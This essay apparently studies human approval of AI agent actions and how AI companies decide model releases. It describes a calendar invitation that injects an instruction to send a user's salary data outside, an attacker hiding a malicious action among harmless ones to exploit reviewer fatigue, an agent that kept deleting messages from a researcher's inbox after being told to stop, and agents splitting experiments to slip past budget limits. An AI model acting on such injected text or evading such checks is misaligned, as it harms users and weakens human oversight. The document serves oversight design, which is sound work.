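However good the critic is, someone has to decide whether the agent goes ahead, and nobody can decide that carefully thousands of times a day. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions wait for a person. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops it, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking pays when

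*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose one command in 10,000 does serious damage, at a loss of $200,000, so the expected loss is $20 per command. Asking a developer for permission costs $2, or about a minute and a half of her time. If she stops 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, asking prevents $3.40 of expected loss per command. If she stops 5%, as they did after 50 or more prompts, it prevents only $1, half of what asking costs.

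So *d* depends on how often the agent asks. If a session has 100 such commands and the developer's catch rate falls from 17% to 5% halfway through, asking about the first 50 gains $70 and asking about the rest loses $50. If yesterday's prompts wore her out and she starts the session at 5%, every request loses money.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them hard to judge. One simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly and then got steadily worse. When the reviewer was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it was sent only 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows what follows if people tire in this way. In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit the fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless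 ones. The malicious action was approved 40% of the time when the system requested approval for 88% of routine actions.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a $200,000 loss the same way whether the company can restore its database from a backup or has destroyed the only copy. If it can restore the data, people still have a chance to notice the mistake and limit the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore requires an agent to ask permission before any irreversible action, however confident it is, as well as when its confidence is low or the action exceeds its budget.

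The rule also depends on whose losses count. Suppose one in ten proposed benefit cuts is wrong, a caseworker catches half of the errors, and each check costs $8. If a wrong cut costs the agency $100 in appeals work, a check saves the agency $5 on average, so an agency that counts only its own losses will skip it. But if the wrong cut also costs the claimant $2,000 in late fees and a lost flat, the check saves her $100 on average.

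Nobody knows *p* exactly either. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one command in 100,000 is harmful and a 10% chance that one in 1,000 is. The average is still about one in 10,000, so the rule gives the same answer as before. But over a million commands, the company will probably lose about $2 million and might lose $200 million. If the larger loss would bankrupt the company, it should ask more often than the rule suggests, or run fewer commands until it knows more. People can also disagree about what counts as harmful. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

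Finally, the rule treats each action separately, although agents build on their own mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* the cost of a review, *h* the harm from one isolated unreviewed action and *β* the rate at which errors spread, the average cost per action is

(1 − *a*)*r* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

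When *h* is less than *r*, this is lowest at *a* = (*r* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the book's example, a review costs three times the harm it directly prevents, but because errors spread, reviewing about a fifth of the actions still gives the lowest total. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error, so it overstates the benefit of review.

### Sorting actions into tiers

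An organisation can't estimate these quantities for every action, but it can sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. Surapani and colleagues would require a person's approval for external messages, changes to permissions, payments, deletions and putting new software into service. The benefits agency might sort its agent's actions like this:

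| Action | If it is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read one claimant's payroll record | Little harm if the data stay inside the agency | Runs automatically and leaves a log entry |
| Send a letter asking for a payslip | A nuisance | Runs after an automatic check |
| Suspend a payment | The agency can repay the money, but the claimant may miss her rent | A caseworker |
| Order an employer to deduct wages | The employer learns of the debt, and the claimant loses pay | A named officer |
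| Delete the file of a disputed claim | Nobody can reconstruct the case | Never the agent |

Anthropic's coding agent has a category like the one in the last row. In auto mode, Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or passwords outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the agent goes back to asking the user. Asking makes sense then because actions like the ones just blocked are much more likely to be harmful. If one in 100 of them is harmful, asking is worth $340 in the earlier example, even at a 17% catch rate.

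Users could also set the tiers themselves. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The agent asked one group to approve each action. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

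The people who set rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who reviewed every action blocked 60%. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they said yes two-thirds of the time when the agent asked. For example, 31 of the 35 rule-setters chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of those 31 then approved the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who reviewed every action. Setting a rule may have made people feel protected. The groups were small, and Yan assigned some later participants to the rules group without randomising. Still, the result suggests that "ask" should not be counted as a safeguard in itself.

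Software also makes sorting mistakes. Yan had a language model label tools by their likely consequences. A "never" rule based on those labels missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

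### What "allow this action?" leaves out

Even when the system asks the right person about the right action, the prompt may not show her what she is agreeing to. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant reads it, then proposes to look up the salary and send an email. If the prompt asks only whether to allow an email, the request looks ordinary to her. She can't see that the instruction came from a stranger, or that the assistant would use her access to the personnel system, when she meant only to let it read her calendar.

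Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. A yes-or-no prompt can put the user in the same position. Surapani and colleagues want the prompt to show the operation, its destination, the data involved, the sources that influenced the request and the limits of what the user delegated. They also want the user to be able to approve the operation once, edit it or narrow it. In their example, though, software refuses both the salary lookup and the email because neither was part of the task, and the user then reviews the refusal. That order seems better because the check works even if the user doesn't spot the trick.

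Coding agents have a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, the permission prompt gave users too little information to decide.

More detailed prompts take longer to read. In the $200,000 example, a prompt that raised the catch rate from 5% to 17% would be worth an extra $2.40, but if it took twice as long to read, it would cost another $2. Detailed prompts are therefore worth it mainly for the upper tiers. Surapani and colleagues don't test how much more detail would help.

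### Plans, limits and stopping halfway

An agent can also ask less often by seeking approval for a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 commercial systems that ask for permission while the agent works, and most ask about single commands. One exception, the coding agent Devin, has the user approve a plan at the start and the finished code change at the end. Claude Code users seem to read plans, but a plan to "notify affected claimants" doesn't specify who is affected. The agent should have to ask again before taking any upper-tier action that the plan didn't specify.

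The most common way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" button. The problem, according to the survey, is that each click expands what the agent may do and nothing reduces it again. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

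Permission should therefore cover only what a task needs and end when the task does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent handing part of its job to another agent pass on only the access that part needs, such as permission to read certain rows of a database. Surapani and colleagues note that digital permissions usually expire at a set time, so they can outlast the job they were granted for. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. If the benefits agency tested version 2 of its AI only on claims with one pay packet a month, the AI's permission to act alone should lapse when version 3 arrives or when a claimant has two pay packets in a month.

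A person also needs to be able to withdraw permission during a task. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The stop has to be in software that every action passes through, because the model may not follow an instruction. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that checking permission as agents work wouldn't add much delay, because agents are slow enough. Stopping everything the agent has already started is harder. If a traveller cancels a booking while a second agent is about to pay for it, that agent's authority has to end too, and Surapani and colleagues found no standard mechanism for this. Stopping can also leave work unfinished, for instance with half of the agency's records moved to a new database, so the plan should specify safe places to stop.

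### Two approvers, and an approver who doesn't answer

Banks have long required two people to approve large payments. If two reviewers each stop 17% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, they stop 31% between them. In the running example, the second reviewer adds $2.82 of protection for $2. If the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already signed, and stops only 5% of the dangerous commands the first one missed, the added protection falls to 83 cents. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably use different evidence. For a wage deduction, one officer could check the debt calculation while another checks the claimant's payslips. A second reviewer also protects against a dishonest or frightened colleague, a benefit that catch rates for honest mistakes don't measure.

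An approver may not answer a request in time. If the request is for a wage deduction, the agent should not proceed without an answer. The request should expire after a few days and go to a named deputy with fresh data, so that nobody approves it a month later on outdated facts. The agent can proceed without an answer if the action is protective, brief and reversible. For example, if it sees a stranger using a caseworker's password, it could lock the account for an hour unless someone objects. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a compromise in which the agent acts provisionally and reverses the action if the answer is no. That works for a change to a draft file, but not for a letter that an employer has already read.

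Waiting wastes less time if the agent has something else to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. In the model, an agent with other work left can do better by asking early, because the answer may arrive while it works. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Across 864 simulated cases, coordinating the agents this way lowered the modelled cost by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules. Wang and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly, so their method reduces *c* but not *d*.

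### What ethics boards have learned about permission

For decades, studies on people have needed approval from a research ethics board before they can start. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a single study of brain injuries through ethics review at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The median wait for permission was 114 days, and waits ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days in Britain. Fourteen countries classified the study as observational, while France and Hungary classified it as interventional.

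No board rejected the study, but the reviews had some use because boards asked about consent forms, blood samples and privacy. Duplicated review was slow, though. The median wait was 98 days where one central approval covered the whole country, and 189 days where other hospitals' boards then re-examined the entire protocol.

Boards also disagree within one country. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a quality-improvement study through 14 American boards. Two discussed it at a full meeting and twelve used a faster procedure. Eleven of the 14 sites had to obtain documented consent from participants. The boards took 14 days on average, but researchers had already spent 45 days preparing their submissions, so needing permission can delay work even before anyone asks for it. Patel and colleagues partly attribute the long preparation to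 unclear rules. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) reviewed the wider evidence and found a clear burden only for studies that several local boards had to approve.

Critics argue that review delays kill people by holding up treatments. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026) cites a project that cut review time from 63 days to 18.8, which is good evidence that much of the delay is avoidable. The blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewing a book by the physician Simon Whitney, offers the much bolder estimate that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands.

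Nobody has good enough data to confirm or refute the first half of that estimate. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the country had about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs), and that one federal agency aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. The University of Pennsylvania quotes the GAO's finding that the two responsible agencies "have not assessed IRB effectiveness", largely because they hadn't settled on a way to do it. Board members seldom find out how well their reviews work either. In *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members*, members explained how they knew they had done a good job, and 15 of the 47 coded answers mentioned feedback, while five mentioned how the research turned out.

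Boards may also prevent harm that no record shows, because researchers who expect a review don't propose their worst ideas. So after half a century, people can measure *c* for ethics review fairly well but still can't measure the harm that review prevents. An organisation that requires permission for AI actions could easily end up in the same position, since it will notice every delay but few of the accidents it prevents. It should at least record what reviewers refuse and check later whether they were right.

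### Routine actions without a person

The case for approving routine actions automatically is strong. In the running example, a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands reduces the expected loss from $20 to $2.20. Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of what its classifier missed, and at that rate, also asking a person would save about 11 cents. To justify a prompt that costs $2, the person would have to stop 91% of the remaining dangerous commands.

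In the third group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action themselves. The model spared people nearly half the prompts, but the study was too small to show whether this affected safety.

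Asking about everything also leads users to switch off checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the old default kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Routine actions should therefore run automatically, with a log and an occasional audit, so that people can save their attention for the upper tiers.

### Decisions that should stay human anyway

If software keeps improving, the rule may eventually favour automatic approval in the upper tiers too. Some people would still object, because being right doesn't give anyone authority. A passer-by who would sentence a thief more fairly than the judge still has no right to sentence him. John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions can lose legitimacy when algorithms make them in ways people can't understand or take part in, even if the results are good. When a state takes part of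 a cleaner's wages, it uses power the public lent to officials, and she can reasonably expect an official to answer for it.

Accountability is a related reason to require permission, because an official can explain a decision, apologise or lose her job. Andreas Matthias warned in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody with enough control over learning machines to answer for what they do. A human signature closes this gap only if the signer could really have refused, since otherwise she takes the blame for a decision she didn't control.

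A claimant who loses her rent money to an error gets little comfort from knowing that a human made it. If software got 2% of 6,000 monthly benefit cuts wrong and officials deciding alone got 4% wrong, leaving the decisions to officials would wrong another 120 people a month. That is a strong reason not to hand the whole decision back to people.

The objection that officials add their own errors is weaker when an official has only a veto. If the software proposes cuts and she can only refuse them, she can't add any wrong ones. The agency pays for her time and loses some correct cuts, but no claimant is worse off. A veto therefore suits cuts, deductions and other acts that harm the person they fall on. It works badly for benefit awards, where a wrong refusal does the harm, so software could approve awards without review and send proposed refusals to an official.

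People also have to choose the numbers in the rule. They can't work out from an accuracy score how to weigh a claimant's flat against an hour of a caseworker's time, or how many wrong cuts the public should tolerate. Officials who make these choices should do so openly, and voters should be able to remove them from office. When an AI company decides whether to release a model, the people who set the value of *L* may also profit from the release.

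## Who inside an AI company can stop a release?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior managers can approve a new model before any board member has agreed to it. Most of the people who can stop a release at these companies have to intervene to do so, and if they do nothing, the model is released. Google DeepMind's published rule requires approval before the company releases its most dangerous models, but the company discloses little about who gives that approval.

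An invented case makes the procedures easier to compare. A company plans to launch a model on Thursday. On Monday, a test suggests that the model might give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The result is borderline, and the reviewers want two more weeks.

### OpenAI: an advisory group and a committee that can intervene

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's procedure, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and deals with harms on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

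Before a launch, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached the "High" danger threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. If the model has reached the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report about the planned protections. The group can then recommend launching, ask for more testing of the protections, or recommend stronger ones. It is supposed to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

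The recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model above the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the same executive decides whether they do. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. In the invented case, Altman could therefore launch on Thursday even if the group asked for two more weeks.

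There are reasonable arguments for letting one executive decide. It makes clear who should answer for the decision, and a group that could delay a launch indefinitely could block it without ever having to conclude that the model was dangerous. But the people who know most about the test results can then only advise.

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, has more power. Under the framework, it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The memorandum explicitly authorizes the committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

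That is a real veto, but the framework doesn't require a launch to wait for the committee's approval. In the invented case, committee members would have to learn about the disagreement after Monday, understand it and agree to act before Thursday. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. That should help, but a briefing from the executive who wants to launch is a weak substitute for hearing from the reviewers who disagree.

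The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company and owns 26% of it. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, joined the foundation's board in September and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. These appointments reduce the conflict of interest. But Aprill points out that outsiders can hardly judge how well the arrangement works, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about it.

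### Anthropic: two approvals, then the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has applied since 8 July. It gives a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of approving development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. In the invented case, the officer could withhold approval until the reviewers had finished.

Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. Its experts draft the report, and other employees look for weaknesses in the methods and gaps in the analysis. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can proceed. Once they have approved the report, they send it, with the internal criticism,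 to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors.

Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis first. The Trust gets regular briefings on training, tests and protections, so its members may know about a problem before launch, but they would have to raise it themselves.

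The policy doesn't specify what happens if Amodei wants to launch and the officer refuses. Read literally, it requires both of them to approve. But the officer is a member of staff, and the policy leaves open who appoints and can dismiss them. The officer would be much harder to pressure if only the board could dismiss them.

Anthropic does need explicit approval of the Risk Report from both the board and the Trust in one case. This applies when it concludes that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, and the argument that its own models add little to that risk plays a major role in its decision to go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute that studies AI governance, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. The requirement puts the strictest check where the temptation to rationalise is probably greatest. But the policy doesn't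 specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". If Amodei and the officer make that judgement, they also decide whether the board and the Trust have to approve the report.

Anthropic's employees have more ways to object than most. At least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. These measures make it harder to hide a bad decision, but an employee who finds one can't delay the launch.

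### What the Trust can do about a launch

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the Trust, a body of five trustees, to hold its directors to account. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but the law doesn't make them answer to the public for how they do it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, which let the trustees elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. It also gave them a right to advance notice of certain key actions.

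The trustees can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. They have no financial stake in the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Anthropic announced, for example, that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

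When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, its founders secured voting power of their own. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before such a sale, describes a single special share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, whose members he thinks are better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

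The Trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in October, before the share sale. The Trust's directors therefore had three of the six votes, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Responsible Scaling Policy largely settles that question for ordinary releases by giving the decision to Amodei and the officer. The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It could replace directors who tolerated reckless launches, and new directors could replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than the three days in the invented case. The Trust therefore acts as a check on Anthropic's conduct over years, and only rarely on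 the release of a particular model.

### Google DeepMind: approval by an unnamed body

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. Staff test models against earlier warning levels so that they have time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, they write a safety case, and the company reviews it before launching the model externally. The framework's third version, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

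In the invented case, the launch would wait for the review if Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the critical level. A borderline test result would leave that decision in doubt, and the people making it could avoid the review by finding that the model falls just short. OpenAI's procedure has the same weakness, because much depends on whether a model counts as "High".

Outsiders also can't tell whether the approval comes from independent-minded safety researchers or from the managers whose product is about to launch. The framework's previous version mentioned three bodies that might review a response plan: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust and Compliance Council. It didn't list their members or explain what happens if they disagree with the chief executive.

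The strictness of a rule about launches also depends on what counts as a launch. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "experimental" and published its safety documentation some weeks later. The delay doesn't prove that nobody had reviewed the model before its release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Leadership appoints the advisory group. The foundation appoints the company's directors. | The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer. The Trust elects four of seven directors. | Not stated in the framework |
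| What do they see? | The group sees reports on dangerous abilities and on safeguards. The committee can demand reports. | The officer sees the Risk Report and internal criticism. The board and Trust see them after approval. | The safety case for each critical level reached |
| Do they advise or veto? | The group advises. The committee can halt a release. | The officer must approve. The board and Trust must approve only in special cases. | The reviewing body must approve. |
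| What if they haven't finished? | Leadership can launch anyway. | The launch waits for the officer, but not usually for the board or Trust. | The launch waits if the model has reached a critical level. |

OpenAI could fix the largest weakness in its procedure by adding one rule. If leadership rejected the advisory group's recommendation, or decided without one, the launch would wait until the Safety and Security Committee had voted. The committee would review only these launches, so the rule would add little work or delay unless they were common, in which case the directors ought to know how often leadership acts without its own experts' support.

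Anthropic could do the same by sending any disagreement between Amodei and the officer to the board. The main drawback is that reviewers might not disagree formally because they don't want to cause trouble. Each company would therefore need to let a single reviewer trigger the vote, and protect anyone who did.

### How much review has passed to AI agents

All these procedures rely on the people at the top receiving an accurate account of the model, and AI agents increasingly help to produce that account. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to agents inside the companies. The report comes from Apollo Research, the company that tested Claude Code's classifier. It divides the work into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

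Agents already do most of the first kind of work. They write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, and in August about 30,000 were working there at any one time. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result.

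Review has also shifted largely from people to automated monitors. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people check less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the companies. OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitoring system passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions to human reviewers. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read no more than about one in a million.

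People can oversee a large volume of work by reading a small part of it, if they read the right part, so the percentage alone is not damning. Most of what a coding agent does is routine, and no company had a manager read everything its human engineers typed. The more worrying figure is the 50 transcripts out of 100,000 that software has already marked as suspicious.

Suppose that 200 of a week's 100,000 flags show something seriously wrong. Reviewers who picked 50 flags a week at random would find a serious one about every ten weeks. For half of the 50 to be serious, the software that ranks the flags would have to make serious ones 250 times more common among the 50 than among all flags. It may well manage that, since other software filters and summarises the flags before anyone sees them. But reviewers then depend on software for both the choice of cases and the summaries, and Anthropic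 acknowledges that it hasn't extensively tested these last steps.

The same thing happens to the evidence about a new model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents generate data and test environments for evaluations, then filter, summarise and analyse the findings. An executive who reads the report has formal authority over the release, but much of the real authority may lie with the agent that chose which findings to put on the first page. A release committee that reads only an AI-written summary could be steered without knowing it, much like the analysts in Anthropic's coin-flip experiment.

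The simplest protection is to have someone who didn't write the report trace its few decisive claims back to the original transcripts. This would take days rather than weeks and do more good than another summary.

### Which decisions must stay with people?

People still make the go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that decision-making is the least advanced part of the handoff to AI agents, with chief executives, chief scientists, responsible scaling officers and safety committees giving the consequential approvals, but they expect this to change. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was setting the direction. Companies have suggested that agents may be developing their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

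No company has published a clear list of decisions that it will reserve for humans however capable its agents become. OpenAI's framework gives release decisions to the chief executive or "a person designated by them". Taken literally, that wording excludes an AI system, though it was almost certainly not written for that purpose. Anthropic's policy gives its decisions to the chief executive and the officer, and the board can change the policy.

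In an amendment to its share-offering documents, filed on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. Pistillo and colleagues observe that the company didn't specify which decisions. The statement shows that Anthropic takes the question seriously, but it isn't a promise, and an employee couldn't cite it when an agent approves something it shouldn't.

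Pistillo and colleagues suggest what a list might include:

- approving an expensive initial training run
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing a partly trained model as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

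Internal deployment belongs on the list because a model can do damage before any customer sees it. It can, for instance, write its successor's code or help design its successor's tests. Weakening oversight may be the most important item, since a mistake there makes every later mistake harder to notice. It is also easy to overlook. An engineer who exempts one noisy process from monitoring probably thinks of it as maintenance, and a classification of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI omits such decisions.

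"Scaling up experiments" is more doubtful. A company with 30,000 agents may scale up experiments hundreds of times a day, and if a person has to approve each one, they will start approving them without review. The company could instead set a computing budget for each line of research and require permission to exceed it. The budget should apply to the total, because an agent could get around a per-experiment limit, deliberately or not, by splitting one large experiment into twenty small ones.

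Software should be able to pause a training run without waiting for human approval, because a pause is protective and easy to undo, but a person should decide whether the run restarts. If agents can pause work freely, a faulty or hostile one could keep interrupting safety research. Keeping each pause short and alerting a person immediately limits that damage.

A list of decisions reserved for humans would also need to specify what counts as a human decision. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how they keep approvers from rubber-stamping, and any case in which an agent made a reserved decision. They also propose ways to measure both. Even without measurements, a published list would help employees recognise and report breaches.

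### What happened when companies and their boards disagreed

Written powers show what a review body may do, but companies have sometimes easily dissolved or ignored such bodies. In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. It was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

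The dispute over whether James belonged on the council led to its closure because of the way Google had set it up. Google had chosen the members itself, without a process it could defend when employees objected. The council also had no authority over any product, so Google could close it with a blog post without stopping any project.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the company asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, despite pleas from board members not to.

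Nine board members resigned. By then Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had paused the project in response to the criticism. Public disagreement stopped the drones, at least for a while, after the board's vote had failed to. Advice can work when the company is undecided or doesn't mind much, as the face-recognition decision shows, but the drone project shows that it does little when the chief executive is sure he is right and wants to act quickly, which is when a check is most useful.

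A company can also forget to ask for approval, or choose not to. OpenAI and Microsoft once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in Bing, on a small scale in India, before the board had reviewed it. A rule requiring approval isn't enough if engineers can launch without it, so the software that puts a model into service should block any launch that hasn't been approved.

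OpenAI's board, which governed the non-profit that controlled the company, had much more power than any of these bodies. In November 2023, the directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

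Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Because the dispute was not over a release, it does not show that staff and investors will always defeat a board that objects to a dangerous model. The directors also explained very little to the public, so employees who might have supported them had almost no basis for doing so.

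But the case shows that a legal right can be nearly useless if the people a company depends on won't accept its use. It also suggests that boards need smaller powers. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares, so directors will hesitate to do it and others will resist. Holding one model back for two weeks is much less disruptive, and employees can see the reason if the directors publish it. OpenAI's committee now has the power to hold a model back. Anthropic's Trust mostly has the larger kind of power, since outside the special cases it affects releases by choosing directors.

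### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board separate funding and the power to give the company orders. The board, an outside body that began taking cases in 2020, decides whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board and added $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the first trustees and the board's first co-chairs, so the board wasn't wholly independent at the start. But Meta can't take back money already in the trust if it dislikes a ruling, whereas Google could end its council overnight.

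Meta must carry out an Oversight Board ruling on a post within seven days unless doing so would break the law. In 2021 the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. It upheld the suspension but rejected the indefinite penalty, because Meta's rules didn't provide for one, and gave the company six months to set a proper one. In response, Meta changed the suspension to two years.

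Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a single post, but it has much less authority over wider decisions. When the board recommends a change to Meta's rules, the company has to reply but doesn't have to agree. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board had no power to delay these changes, which affected billions of posts, and later criticised Meta for making them hastily and outside its normal procedure.

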